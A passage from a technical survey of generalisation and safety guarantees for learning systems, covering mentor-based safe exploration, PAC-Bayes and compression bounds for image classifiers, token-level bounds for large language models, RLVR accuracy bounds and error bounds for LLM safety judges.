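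Imperfect detectors can still be useful. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested neural agents in CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Several ways of deciding when to ask a supervisor for help all improved performance. But as with the calibrated uncertainty that SOOPER and ActSafe assume, no theorem connects these detectors to the distance that the proof requires.

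Even with a perfect distance measure, high dimension would make the guarantee useless in practice. If a representation has 4,000 dimensions, reducing average regret to 0.1 takes about 10⁸⁰⁰² steps, more than the 10⁵⁰¹⁴ episodes of the tabular estimate. The texts a model actually processes may occupy far fewer dimensions, but that would have to be proved too. The bound also grows with the number of actions. Plaut and colleagues handle more than two actions by running a copy of the learner for each, then adding up the regret of all the copies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound would be 100,000 times larger, even for an agent that asked about one token at a time.

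### What if the mentor is wrong?

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent can meet them and still make every error the mentor would make. A mentor with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 steps, and an agent with zero regret is no safer. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

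The proof also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy from the known class, so that some policy in the class predicts every answer correctly. A tired doctor who gives different answers to the same X-ray breaks this assumption. Bounds for learners without a perfect policy in the class typically allow about √T mistakes, which is too many for the last reduction to yield a useful result, according to the later paper. One wrong answer can also cause harm in other cases, because the agent stores it and may treat the same action as familiar for every nearby input.

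Kosoy's agent depends even more directly on the advisor, since it treats any action the advisor might take as free of traps. It can therefore learn safely from an advisor who is usually mediocre, but not from one who is occasionally reckless. Cohen and Hutter argue that it is safer to rely on a mentor who acts than on one who watches the agent and intervenes. People may be unlikely to stumble into a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, yet still fail to recognise that sequence when an agent begins it.

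## How did error bounds for deep networks become informative?

The safety proofs fail for neural networks because they have to cover every function a network could represent. Error bounds for image classifiers used to be uninformative for a similar reason, even though a classifier does not explore and its training examples are drawn independently from a fixed source. Since 2017, researchers have computed informative bounds for classifiers with far more weights than training examples, but nearly always by changing the network first.

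The older bounds depend on the size of the network. With a million 32-bit weights and 60,000 training examples, the bound for a choice among N classifiers allows a gap of about 13.6 between training error and true error, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bounds based on the VC dimension don't depend on the precision of the weights. But Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights, so these bounds need at least as many examples as weights. Dziugaite and Roy trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A network with just 72 units in its first layer has more weights than that.

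Other bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2019) lists several. One grows like 2^L R^L / √n, where n is the number of examples, L is the number of layers and R is a limit on the norm of each layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). With five layers, R = 10 and 60,000 examples, this is about 13,000. Dziugaite and Roy checked the best bounds of this type on normally trained networks and found that they were vacuous too.

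### Networks can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed why sharpening these bounds would not be enough. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the real labels. A network with 1.65 million weights learned all the random labels, and training took only a few times longer than with the real ones. Its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. When trained on the real labels, the same network also reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it got 86% of new images right. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels.

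A bound that depends only on the network's architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples allows the same gap between training error and true error whether the labels are real or random. With random labels, the actual gap is about 90 percentage points. A correct bound must allow at least that much, so it is useless for the real labels.

This argument applies to *Rademacher complexity*, a standard measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels on average. For these networks, it is close to its maximum. The argument also applies to *uniform stability*, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, because this too is a property of the procedure and does not depend on the labels.

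The experiment rules out the possibility that training uses only a simple part of what the network can represent, at least if that part is the same for all data. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a simple class of functions could not fit random labels, so a network limited to one would have made many mistakes on its training images. Explicit methods for preventing overfitting, such as penalising large weights, don't account for the difference either. Zhang and colleagues obtained their 86% without any such methods, and adding two of them raised it only to 89%.

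An informative bound therefore has to depend on what the network learned from the particular data.

### A bound that depends on description length

The simplest such bound follows from *Hoeffding's inequality*. For a single classifier h, chosen before anyone sees the n examples,

probability that (true error − training error) ≥ t is at most e^(−2nt²).

Before seeing the data, we also choose a code that gives every possible classifier its own string of bits. If no string is the beginning of another, then the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all classifiers is at most 1, where |h| is the length of h's string. We can therefore divide the permitted failure probability δ among the classifiers, giving each a share of δ × 2^(−|h|). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the size of the gap. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

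true error ≤ training error + √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This is a *compression bound*. With 60,000 examples, if a classifier takes 10,000 bits to describe, the bound on its gap is about 0.24, or 24 percentage points, however many weights it has. Writing out a million 32-bit weights in full again gives a bound of 13.6. Any code is allowed, as long as it is fixed before anyone sees the data.

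The bound can also be used to distinguish real labels from random ones. A network that reproduces random labels in ten classes generally takes at least as many bits to describe as the labels themselves, about 3.3 bits per example. The bound then allows a gap of about 107 percentage points for any number of examples. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, tested this connection by training networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels and then deleting weights. Deleting half the weights caused almost no loss of training accuracy in any network. When they deleted more, the networks that had learned more random labels lost accuracy faster.

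### Why wide regions of good weights help

A compression bound applies to one exact setting of the weights, but many settings may work about equally well. *PAC-Bayes bounds* take advantage of this by using probability distributions over the weights. The *prior* P is a distribution fixed before seeing the data. The *posterior* Q is a distribution chosen afterwards, usually centred on the trained weights. To classify an image, a *randomised network* draws a fresh set of weights from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

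true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where both errors are averages over the random weights. McAllester proved the original version in 1999, and Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, give this one. KL(Q‖P) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on settings that P considered unlikely. If Q is a single setting h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). For a prior that gives h a probability of 2^(−|h|), this equals |h| ln 2, the same term as in the compression bound.

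Suppose the prior P for one weight is uniform between −1 and 1. If the network works only when this weight is within 0.001 of its trained value, Q has to be uniform over an interval of width 0.002, and the weight adds ln(2/0.002), or about 6.9, to the divergence. If the weight can vary by 0.5 in either direction, it adds about 0.7. If its value doesn't matter, Q can equal P and the weight adds nothing. A network surrounded by a wide region of equally good weights therefore has a smaller bound.

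In a *sharper form* of the theorem, the divergence between the two error rates replaces the square root:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n,

where q is the training error and p the true error. The largest p that satisfies this is the bound. It is always below 100%, and much lower than the square-root version when the training error is small.

### The first informative bounds

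Langford and Caruana applied this idea to neural networks in 2001. After training a network, they measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and used these distances to set the width of Q. Their networks had two hidden units and were trained on several hundred examples. In a large network, changing a single weight usually has no measurable effect on the error, so testing weights one at a time doesn't show how far they can all move together.

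Dziugaite and Roy instead optimised the width. They trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Starting from each trained network, they used gradient descent to adjust the centre and width of Q for every weight so as to minimise the bound itself. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, so the bound depends on how far the weights moved from those values rather than on their distance from zero.

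The bounds on true error were between 16.1% and 22.3%, at a confidence level of 96.5%. For one network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was only 5,144, or about 0.011 per weight, so on average the weights needed very little precision. The square-root version would have given this network a bound of about 24%, while the sharper form gave 16.1%. The bounds grew slowly with network size, from 17.0% for a network with 326,000 weights to 22.3% for one with 2.4 million. For a network trained on random labels, the gap in the square-root version alone was 135 percentage points, so the bound was vacuous.

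On 10,000 images not used in training, the randomised networks got between 3.2% and 3.5% wrong, so the bounds were about five or six times the measured error. The original networks got at most 1.8% wrong, but the theorem does not apply to them because it bounds the average error over a cloud of weights. The original weights lie well inside that cloud, but a single set of weights could in principle have a much higher error than the average.

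### From digits to ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues made the description itself as short as possible, using standard methods for fitting networks onto small devices. They *pruned* each network, setting many weights to zero, and *quantised* the rest, so that each took one of a few shared values. They also added random noise to the remaining weights, which again reduces the bound because a description doesn't need digits that the noise would hide.

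On MNIST, Zhou and colleagues kept only 1.5% of a small network's weights, reduced its effective size to 6.23 kibibytes (KiB, 1,024 bytes each) and obtained an error bound of 46%. For ImageNet, they used MobileNet, a network designed for phones, deleted two-thirds of its weights and reached an effective size of 350 KiB. The square-root form of the bound would have been over 120%, but the sharper version they used gave 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The pruned network's measured error was about 40%. They also applied the simpler compression bound to SqueezeNet, which other researchers had already compressed to 0.47 mebibytes, and obtained 98.6% without adding any noise.

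Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues returned to randomised networks and trained them from the start to minimise a bound. Dziugaite and Roy had trained with the square-root version, which is loose when errors are small. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues derived a version better suited to small errors. If the training error is zero and the right-hand side of the sharper form is 0.01, the square-root version gives a bound of 7.1%, and theirs gives 2%.

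They also learned the prior from data, by training a network on one part of the training set and centring the prior on its weights. The bound uses only the other part, and counts only how far the weights move from that centre. It remains valid because the prior doesn't depend on the examples in the second part.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, reduced description length much further. Instead of training a network and then pruning it, they restricted training to a small random subspace:

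weights = random starting weights + M × v,

where M is a fixed random matrix and v is a short list of adjustable numbers. Anyone who knows the random starting weights and M can reconstruct the whole network from v. Lotfi and colleagues also learned a small set of values that the entries of v could take, and used shorter codes for the more common ones. Their best MNIST network took only 0.38 kilobytes to describe.

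The table gives the error bounds that Lotfi and colleagues report for the three methods. The figures in brackets use a prior learned from part of the training data. Guessing gives an error of about 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a bound of 90% or more is vacuous there.

| Method | What changed in the network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Pruned, quantised and made noisy | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
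| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Weights drawn at random for each prediction | 21.7% (1.5%) | 90.0% (16.7%) | none |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Trained in a small subspace and quantised | 11.6% (1.4%) | 58.2% (16.6%) | 93.5% (40.9%) |

The ImageNet result shows how much accuracy a network can lose when its description is shortened. Lotfi and colleagues reduced the description from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes, yet the error bound fell only from 96.5% to about 94%. These figures imply that their compressed network misclassified roughly 70% of its training images, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks misclassify about 20 to 25% of new images.

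### What does a learned prior prove?

Learned priors account for most of the impressive figures in the table, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that such priors explain little about why networks generalise. The bound covers only what happens after the prior is fixed, and by then the network may have learned nearly everything. In their experiments, the best bounds often came from hardly moving the weights away from the prior. The data not used to learn the prior then works as an ordinary test set. When they applied Hoeffding's inequality directly to the network at the centre of the prior, the resulting bound matched or improved on earlier bounds with learned priors.

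This is not a problem for a designer who only wants a certificate, since a certificate doesn't have to explain anything. But it means the most informative bounds rely on a form of testing.

Training can start from a network trained on other data without adding a penalty to the bound, as long as the starting weights don't depend on the new examples. Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet and reduced their CIFAR-10 error bound from 58.2% to 35.1%, without using any CIFAR-10 images to choose the prior. The bound covers only the learning on CIFAR-10.

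With priors that don't depend on the training data, the bounds reflect some known facts about generalisation. Convolutional networks process each part of an image in the same way, and their error bounds on CIFAR-10 are lower than those of fully connected networks of the same size. Shuffling the pixels of every image removes this advantage. With shuffled labels, every bound is 100%. However, the bounds favour smaller networks, while in practice larger ones tend to generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues suspect that better compression might remove this discrepancy.

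### Returning to the original network

All three methods give guarantees for a changed network. To get a guarantee for the original, one could try to show that the two networks almost always agree. Agreement is easy to check on the training images, but the networks may disagree on other images, and a naive bound on that disagreement again depends on the complexity of the full network.

Suzuki and colleagues reduced this dependence by considering only functions close to the compressed network and assuming that each layer's weight matrix is nearly *low-rank*, meaning that a few directions account for most of its effect. For networks with L layers of width m trained on n examples, the usual parameter-counting bound grows like Lm/√n. In the most favourable case, theirs grows like L√(m/n), which is about 32 times smaller at a width of 1,000. But with ten layers of that width and 60,000 examples,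 their bound is still about 1.3 before constants, and therefore vacuous.

### Can uniform convergence ever be enough?

Most of the older bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, meaning that training error is close to true error for every function in some class at once. Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed that the class can't be every function a network might represent, but it could be much smaller, such as only the functions that training produces on a given kind of data. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that uniform convergence can fail even for this smaller class.

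A simplified version of one of their examples uses a linear classifier. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to its label of +1 or −1, and a million noise coordinates unrelated to the label. The squares of the noise coordinates add up to about 200. The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step on 100 examples, which amounts to multiplying each example by its label and adding them up. The signal weight is then 100, and the noise weights are a sum of 100 noise vectors. For a new input, the signal contributes 100 in favour of the correct answer, while the noise typically contributes only about 2 in either direction, so the classifier is practically never wrong.

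Reversing the sign of the noise in all 100 training examples gives a training set that is just as likely as the original. But the classifier's noise weights include each example's original noise, so the reversed noise contributes about −200, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Likewise, a classifier trained on the reversed examples would get every original example wrong. So for almost any training set, the same procedure could have produced a classifier with 100% error on that set and a true error close to zero. A uniform bound on the gap between the two errors must therefore allow for almost 100 percentage points.

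This rules out explaining the success of such a classifier with a uniform bound on the gap in both directions. A bound that only limited how much the true error could exceed the training error might still work, because in the example the training error is far above the true error, which is harmless. The standard techniques, however, bound both directions.

The result also concerns the exact classifier that training produces, whereas most of the informative bounds concern a modified version of it. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, a 2020 reply by Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, used this distinction by bounding both the error of a simpler stand-in and the difference between the stand-in and the original. In the linear example, the stand-in could keep the weight on the signal and discard the noise weights. This requires knowing which parts of the classifier are noise, which is easy in a constructed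 example but hard in a trained network.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found that several published bounds increase with more training data, although real networks make fewer mistakes. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), discusses the possible cause that networks separate the classes clearly only near the training examples, but the experiments gave no strong evidence of this.

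### Can one formula be accurate for every network?

Some researchers hoped to find a measurable property of a trained network that would predict how well it generalises. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 candidate properties on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Some were promising, but others failed surprisingly badly.

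In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues proved that if a network has many more weights than training examples, no error bound computed only from the network and its training data can be accurate for all learning algorithms and all sources of data. Suppose a network fits the labels of 60,000 training images perfectly but has no short description. It might also label all other images correctly, or its answers might be unrelated to their labels. The bound is the same in both cases because the network and the training data are the same. A bound high enough to be correct in the second case is much too high in the first.

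Gastpar and colleagues also proved a limit on bounds that take account of the learning algorithm. If an algorithm learns certain kinds of data well, no bound for it can be accurate on every kind of data.

Neither theorem rules out a bound that is always correct and sometimes informative. Compression bounds are an example. They are low when a short description fits the data and high otherwise, even if a complicated network predicts well. Photographs are also far from arbitrary, so a bound that is accurate for them could still be inaccurate for other data. But an accurate bound for an ordinary, complicated network requires an additional assumption about the data or the training procedure.

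### A bound for unmodified networks?

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports bounds for 30 ImageNet networks, some with more than 600 million weights, without changing any of them. Its theorem assumes only that the examples are i.i.d. and that the loss is bounded. The method divides the space of images into regions, 200 in the experiments, and adds a penalty to the training error that depends on how many training images fall into each region. For a large vision transformer with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, the best bound was 30.0%. For ResNet-50, the three figures were 13.1%, 23.9% and 39.6%.

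The penalty is 26.5 percentage points for both networks, because its formula contains nothing about the network. The theorem can't be correct as stated, since it would also apply to a lookup table that stores all the training images with their labels and gives a wrong answer for every other image. The table's training error is zero, so the theorem would guarantee a true error of at most 26.5%, but the table's true error is close to 100%.

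The mistaken step in the proof holds the trained network fixed and treats the training examples in each region as fresh independent draws, even though the network was trained to fit them. The 30 networks did have test errors below their bounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The step would be valid for a network chosen without using the 1.28 million images, but then Hoeffding's inequality alone would bound the gap at about 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence.

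## What do the bounds for language models guarantee?

Often several tokens could reasonably continue the same text, so researchers usually measure a language model's error with the *log loss* rather than counting each prediction as right or wrong. The log loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 1 bit if p is one half, and about 10 bits if p is one in a thousand. A model that gives all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability always has a loss of log₂ V bits. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this is 15.6 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous.

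The compression bound for image classifiers doesn't apply directly to a language model's log loss, because the bound requires independent examples and a limit on how large the loss can be. Neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other, and the log loss is infinite if the model gives the correct token a probability of zero.

### Whole documents as examples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved both problems in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with uniform guessing:

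smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

Mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over its vocabulary of V tokens, with weight α on the uniform part, keeps every token's probability at or above α/V. The loss then stays within a range of Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits. With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, Δ is about 18.8. Each example is a whole document, with the loss averaged over its tokens, so that the examples are independent.

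If each document counts as one example, a large model has few examples for its size. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, which take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. With 10 million training documents, the compression bound allows a gap of about 156 bits per token. Reducing the gap to 5 bits would require describing the model in about 2 million bits, a thousandth of the original size.

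To compress models this much, Lotfi and colleagues developed SubLoRA. It builds on *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. SubLoRA also restricts the entries of the thin matrices to a small random subspace, as the group had done with image classifiers. SubLoRA produced informative bounds for models with up to 849 million weights, but the model with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text, and the bounds were vacuous for models with enough trainable weights to write well.

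### Every token as an example

A training set contains far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to count each token as an example even though tokens are not independent.

Their proof uses a *martingale*, a running total whose next change is zero on average, given everything that has happened so far. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are one example. The gambler may choose each stake based on earlier results, so the rounds are not independent, but the expected gain in the next round is always zero. For a text, we can take a model's loss on each token and subtract the loss expected given the preceding tokens. The running total of these differences is a martingale, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. *Azuma's inequality* limits such totals in the same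 way that Hoeffding's inequality limits sums of independent numbers.

The rest of the argument is the same as for compression bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

average expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ),

where m is now the number of tokens and P(h) is the model's prior probability, which is higher for models with shorter descriptions. The expected loss averages over fresh draws of each next token, while the text before it stays the same.

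With so many more examples, ordinary quantisation is enough. The largest model that Lotfi and colleagues tested was LLaMA2-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, in a publicly available version with 2 bits per weight. Its description takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits. They measured its loss on Amber, a collection of 1.2 × 10¹² tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and α = 0.1, the loss range is about 18 bits, so the penalty is about

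18 × √(1.4 × 10¹¹ × 0.693 / (2 × 1.2 × 10¹²)) ≈ 3.6 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues report a full bound of 6.39 bits, compared with 15 bits for random guessing. By the same method, the correct token is among the model's 100 most likely choices at least 75% of the time. LLaMA2-7B has a better bound, 4.28 bits, because its description is a tenth as long.

These bounds guarantee better predictions than simple word statistics give. On another collection, GPT-2 had a bound of 7.6 bits, compared with 10.5 for the best model that predicted each token from only the one or two tokens before it, or from overall frequencies.

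### New tokens in old contexts

The token-level bound covers only predictions that follow word sequences found in the training text. For example, when the text contains "The recipe needs two cups of flour", the bound covers how well the model would predict the last word if the writer chose it again and perhaps picked "sugar". Most conversations with a chatbot soon produce a sequence that isn't in the training text, and the bound doesn't cover what the model predicts next.

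A model could have an extra rule that made its predictions useless whenever a text contained a certain phrase missing from the training data. Describing the rule might take a few hundred bits, compared with 140 billion for the rest of LLaMA2-70B, so the bound would hardly change.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the restriction but argue that the bound still reflects real generalisation. The next token varies a great deal even when the preceding text is fixed, so a model can't do well just by memorising the one that appeared. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, and its correlation with accuracy on other tasks was 97.9%. GPT-2 comes in only a few sizes, so this correlation is limited evidence about new contexts.

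The restriction does no harm in some applications, such as antibody design, where biologists often start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which amino acid to change. For models trained on antibody sequences, the bounds were as low as 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

A low bound also doesn't mean people would prefer the model. The versions of LLaMA2 that Meta fine-tuned for conversation had worse bounds than the originals, because they predict ordinary text less accurately.

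### Do the bounds improve with scale?

In the LLaMA2 results, the bound gets worse as the models grow, but all three models were trained on the same amount of text. Developers usually train larger models on more. Under the *Chinchilla* scaling rule, training on about 20 tokens per weight makes the most efficient use of a fixed amount of computation. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applies token-level bounds to Pythia, a family of open models, at the point in training where each model reached this ratio.

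If each weight takes b bits, the description length per training token is C = (b ln 2)/20, whatever the size of the model. With b = 3, C is about 0.1. Azuma's inequality gives a penalty proportional to √C, which would therefore stay the same as models grew. Finzi and colleagues derived a sharper inequality that takes account of how much the loss varies from token to token. In *nats*, a unit equal to 1.44 bits, it limits the gap to about

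C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation loss.

Here Σ measures the variation in the loss, √(2C) is the loss added by smoothing the predictions, and the quantisation loss comes from rounding the weights. In the paper's typical example, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound's four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1. The gap is therefore at most 1.8 nats, compared with a training loss of about 2 nats and a loss of 11 nats from guessing.

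Σ, the quantisation loss and the training loss all fell as the Pythia models grew, and the bounds improved. But the terms C ln V and √(2C) make up more than 90% of the gap in this example, and they don't shrink as long as every weight takes the same number of bits. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, performed so badly after quantisation that Finzi and colleagues left it out.

They also argue that larger models contain less information per training token. Their argument uses a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, compressing each token with the current model, and both then train on that token. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The total length of the transmission, minus the length of the text when compressed with the finished model, is an estimate of the information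 in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly like the square root of the number of weights, which would make C fall with scale.

However, the subtraction requires a lower limit on the length of the text's shortest description given the finished model, and an actual encoding gives only an upper limit. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this step is not rigorous. The estimate also gives worse bounds than counting weights for models with fewer than about 20 to 30 billion weights, which includes every model in the Pythia family.

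### Bounding accuracy on new problems

Users want a model to write good answers, not to predict existing text. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, for example by running tests on the code it writes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gives the first informative bounds for billion-weight models trained this way. These bounds apply to the model's average accuracy on new problems from the same source.

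The model chooses its tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights, so different models draw answers from different distributions. The proof needs a single source of randomness for all models, which the *Gumbel-max trick* provides. For every token in the vocabulary, a computer draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the model's scaled score for that token. The token with the highest total comes next. Each token has exactly the same probability as in ordinary sampling, but the random numbers don't depend on the model. Together with the problem, they determine each model's whole answer.

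A program can check any answer to a stored problem, so, unlike the data from an agent in a maze, the same problems and random numbers can test every possible model. With m problems and n answers to each, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √( (B ln 2 + 2 ln B + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ),

where B is the number of bits needed to describe what training changed. The original model adds nothing to B. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights.

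With about 500,000 problems, the update can be only a few kilobytes if the penalty is to stay near 10 percentage points. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports that this is more than 500 times smaller than a minimal LoRA update. Reinforcement learning works poorly with so few adjustable numbers, because a right-or-wrong verdict contains little information about how to improve an answer.

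Zhu and colleagues therefore first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA update. The bound doesn't depend on how training found the final model, so the teacher can be as large as necessary. A student with a much smaller update learned from the teacher by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. The student has 16 adjustable numbers for each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in total. Fixed random matrices turn these numbers into changes to all the weights in those parts. Finally, Zhu and colleagues rounded each number to one of five values. Training the small update directly with reinforcement learning gave bounds 15% lower on average.

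For mathematics, the compressed update takes 7,726 bits, which is less than a kilobyte, and there were 456,285 training problems. The main part of the penalty is therefore

√(7,726 × 0.693 / (2 × 456,285)) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percentage points. The randomness of the answers, with 64 for each problem, raises this to 8.6 points. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 problems, which adds another 2.2 points, for a total of about 10.9. The same calculation for all four subjects gives these penalties:

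| Subject | Training problems | Compressed update (bits) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

According to the paper, the bounds are 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy. They are also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, so they certify that the model learned something in training that applies to new problems. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

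The theorem also covers tasks with several turns, such as database problems in which the model can run trial queries before it answers. The environment's responses must be either predictable or a fixed function of random noise, so the proof doesn't cover live online tools that change over time. Like the last-iterate guarantees for CMDPs, the theorem applies only to the finished model and doesn't limit what the model does during training.

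As with pretrained image classifiers, the original model must not depend on the training problems. The mathematics problems come from a public collection released in 2024, two years before Qwen3.5. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on some of them, the model may already contain their answers, which the bound doesn't account for. The theorem would then no longer apply, and measured accuracy could be much higher than accuracy on new problems.

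### A bound for safety judges

The result closest to a safety claim concerns *judges*, language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often a fine-tuned judge gives the wrong label, averaged over responses from one fixed model to prompts from one fixed source.

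Lamb and colleagues' method, LoRA-GT, can produce even smaller updates than those of Zhu and colleagues. With one adjustable 2-bit number per layer, the numbers for a 32-layer judge take up only 64 bits. Standard quantisation also stores a 16-bit scale for every layer, which adds 512 bits. LoRA-GT instead uses one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of 10,000 training examples. By Lamb and colleagues' formula, its true error is at most about 21% with the 576-bit description and 14% with the 80-bit one. They tested five judges on four benchmarks, and LoRA-GT gave the tightest bounds in every case.

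An upper limit on a judge's error does not limit the harm it lets through. If one response in 100 is harmful, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 1% of the time, yet it misses every harmful response. The bound also counts missed harms and false alarms together, although their consequences may be very different. It stops applying when the developer updates the monitored model or when users send different kinds of prompts.

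### Prompts, features and stand-ins

One can also leave a model's weights fixed and choose only its prompt. The bound then includes a penalty that grows as the prompt's wording becomes less probable under another language model. Madras and colleagues report that Akinwande and colleagues (2023) obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error this way, but with large data sets such as ImageNet.

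Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used a small set of online comments that human annotators had labelled for hate speech. To reduce the bound's penalty for improbable prompts, they first told the language model that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow, which made such prompts more probable. With the best prompt, "Is this hate speech?", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mislabelled 11.2% of test comments, but the bound on its error rate was 46.8%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

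*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measures a model's complexity by its internal features instead of its weights. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Both the model and the autoencoder stay fixed, so the only choice is which features to keep. The theorem assumes that a single set of a given size contains all the active features for nearly every new text. With 70,000 short test sequences, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The bound for Google's Gemma-2B was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

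The GPT-2 bound includes a penalty of about 7 bits for choosing 24,399 of the 24,576 features. Most of this comes from a poor approximation. Keeping 24,399 features is the same as leaving out 177, and counting the choices that way reduces the penalty to about 1.4 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model would be tighter still, with a penalty below 0.1 bits in this example. They argue that their less direct method is justified because it links generalisation to the sparsity of the model's features.

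In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) obtain bounds for unmodified networks. They bound the error of a simple stand-in model, then measure how often the original network disagrees with it on fresh inputs. The original's error can't exceed the stand-in's error plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, and the original can be any model.

DistilBERT and GPT-2 classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and their stand-ins had updates of about 2 kilobytes. On a loss with a maximum of 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, compared with a measured loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, compared with a measured loss of 0.010. The stand-ins also learned from the unlabelled reviews, so the bound includes the penalty for their size twice, once for their own error and once for the disagreement.

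### What each result gave up

| Result | Quantity bounded | Models | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues (2023) | Log loss on new documents | GPT-2-type models, up to 849 million weights | Grammatical text |
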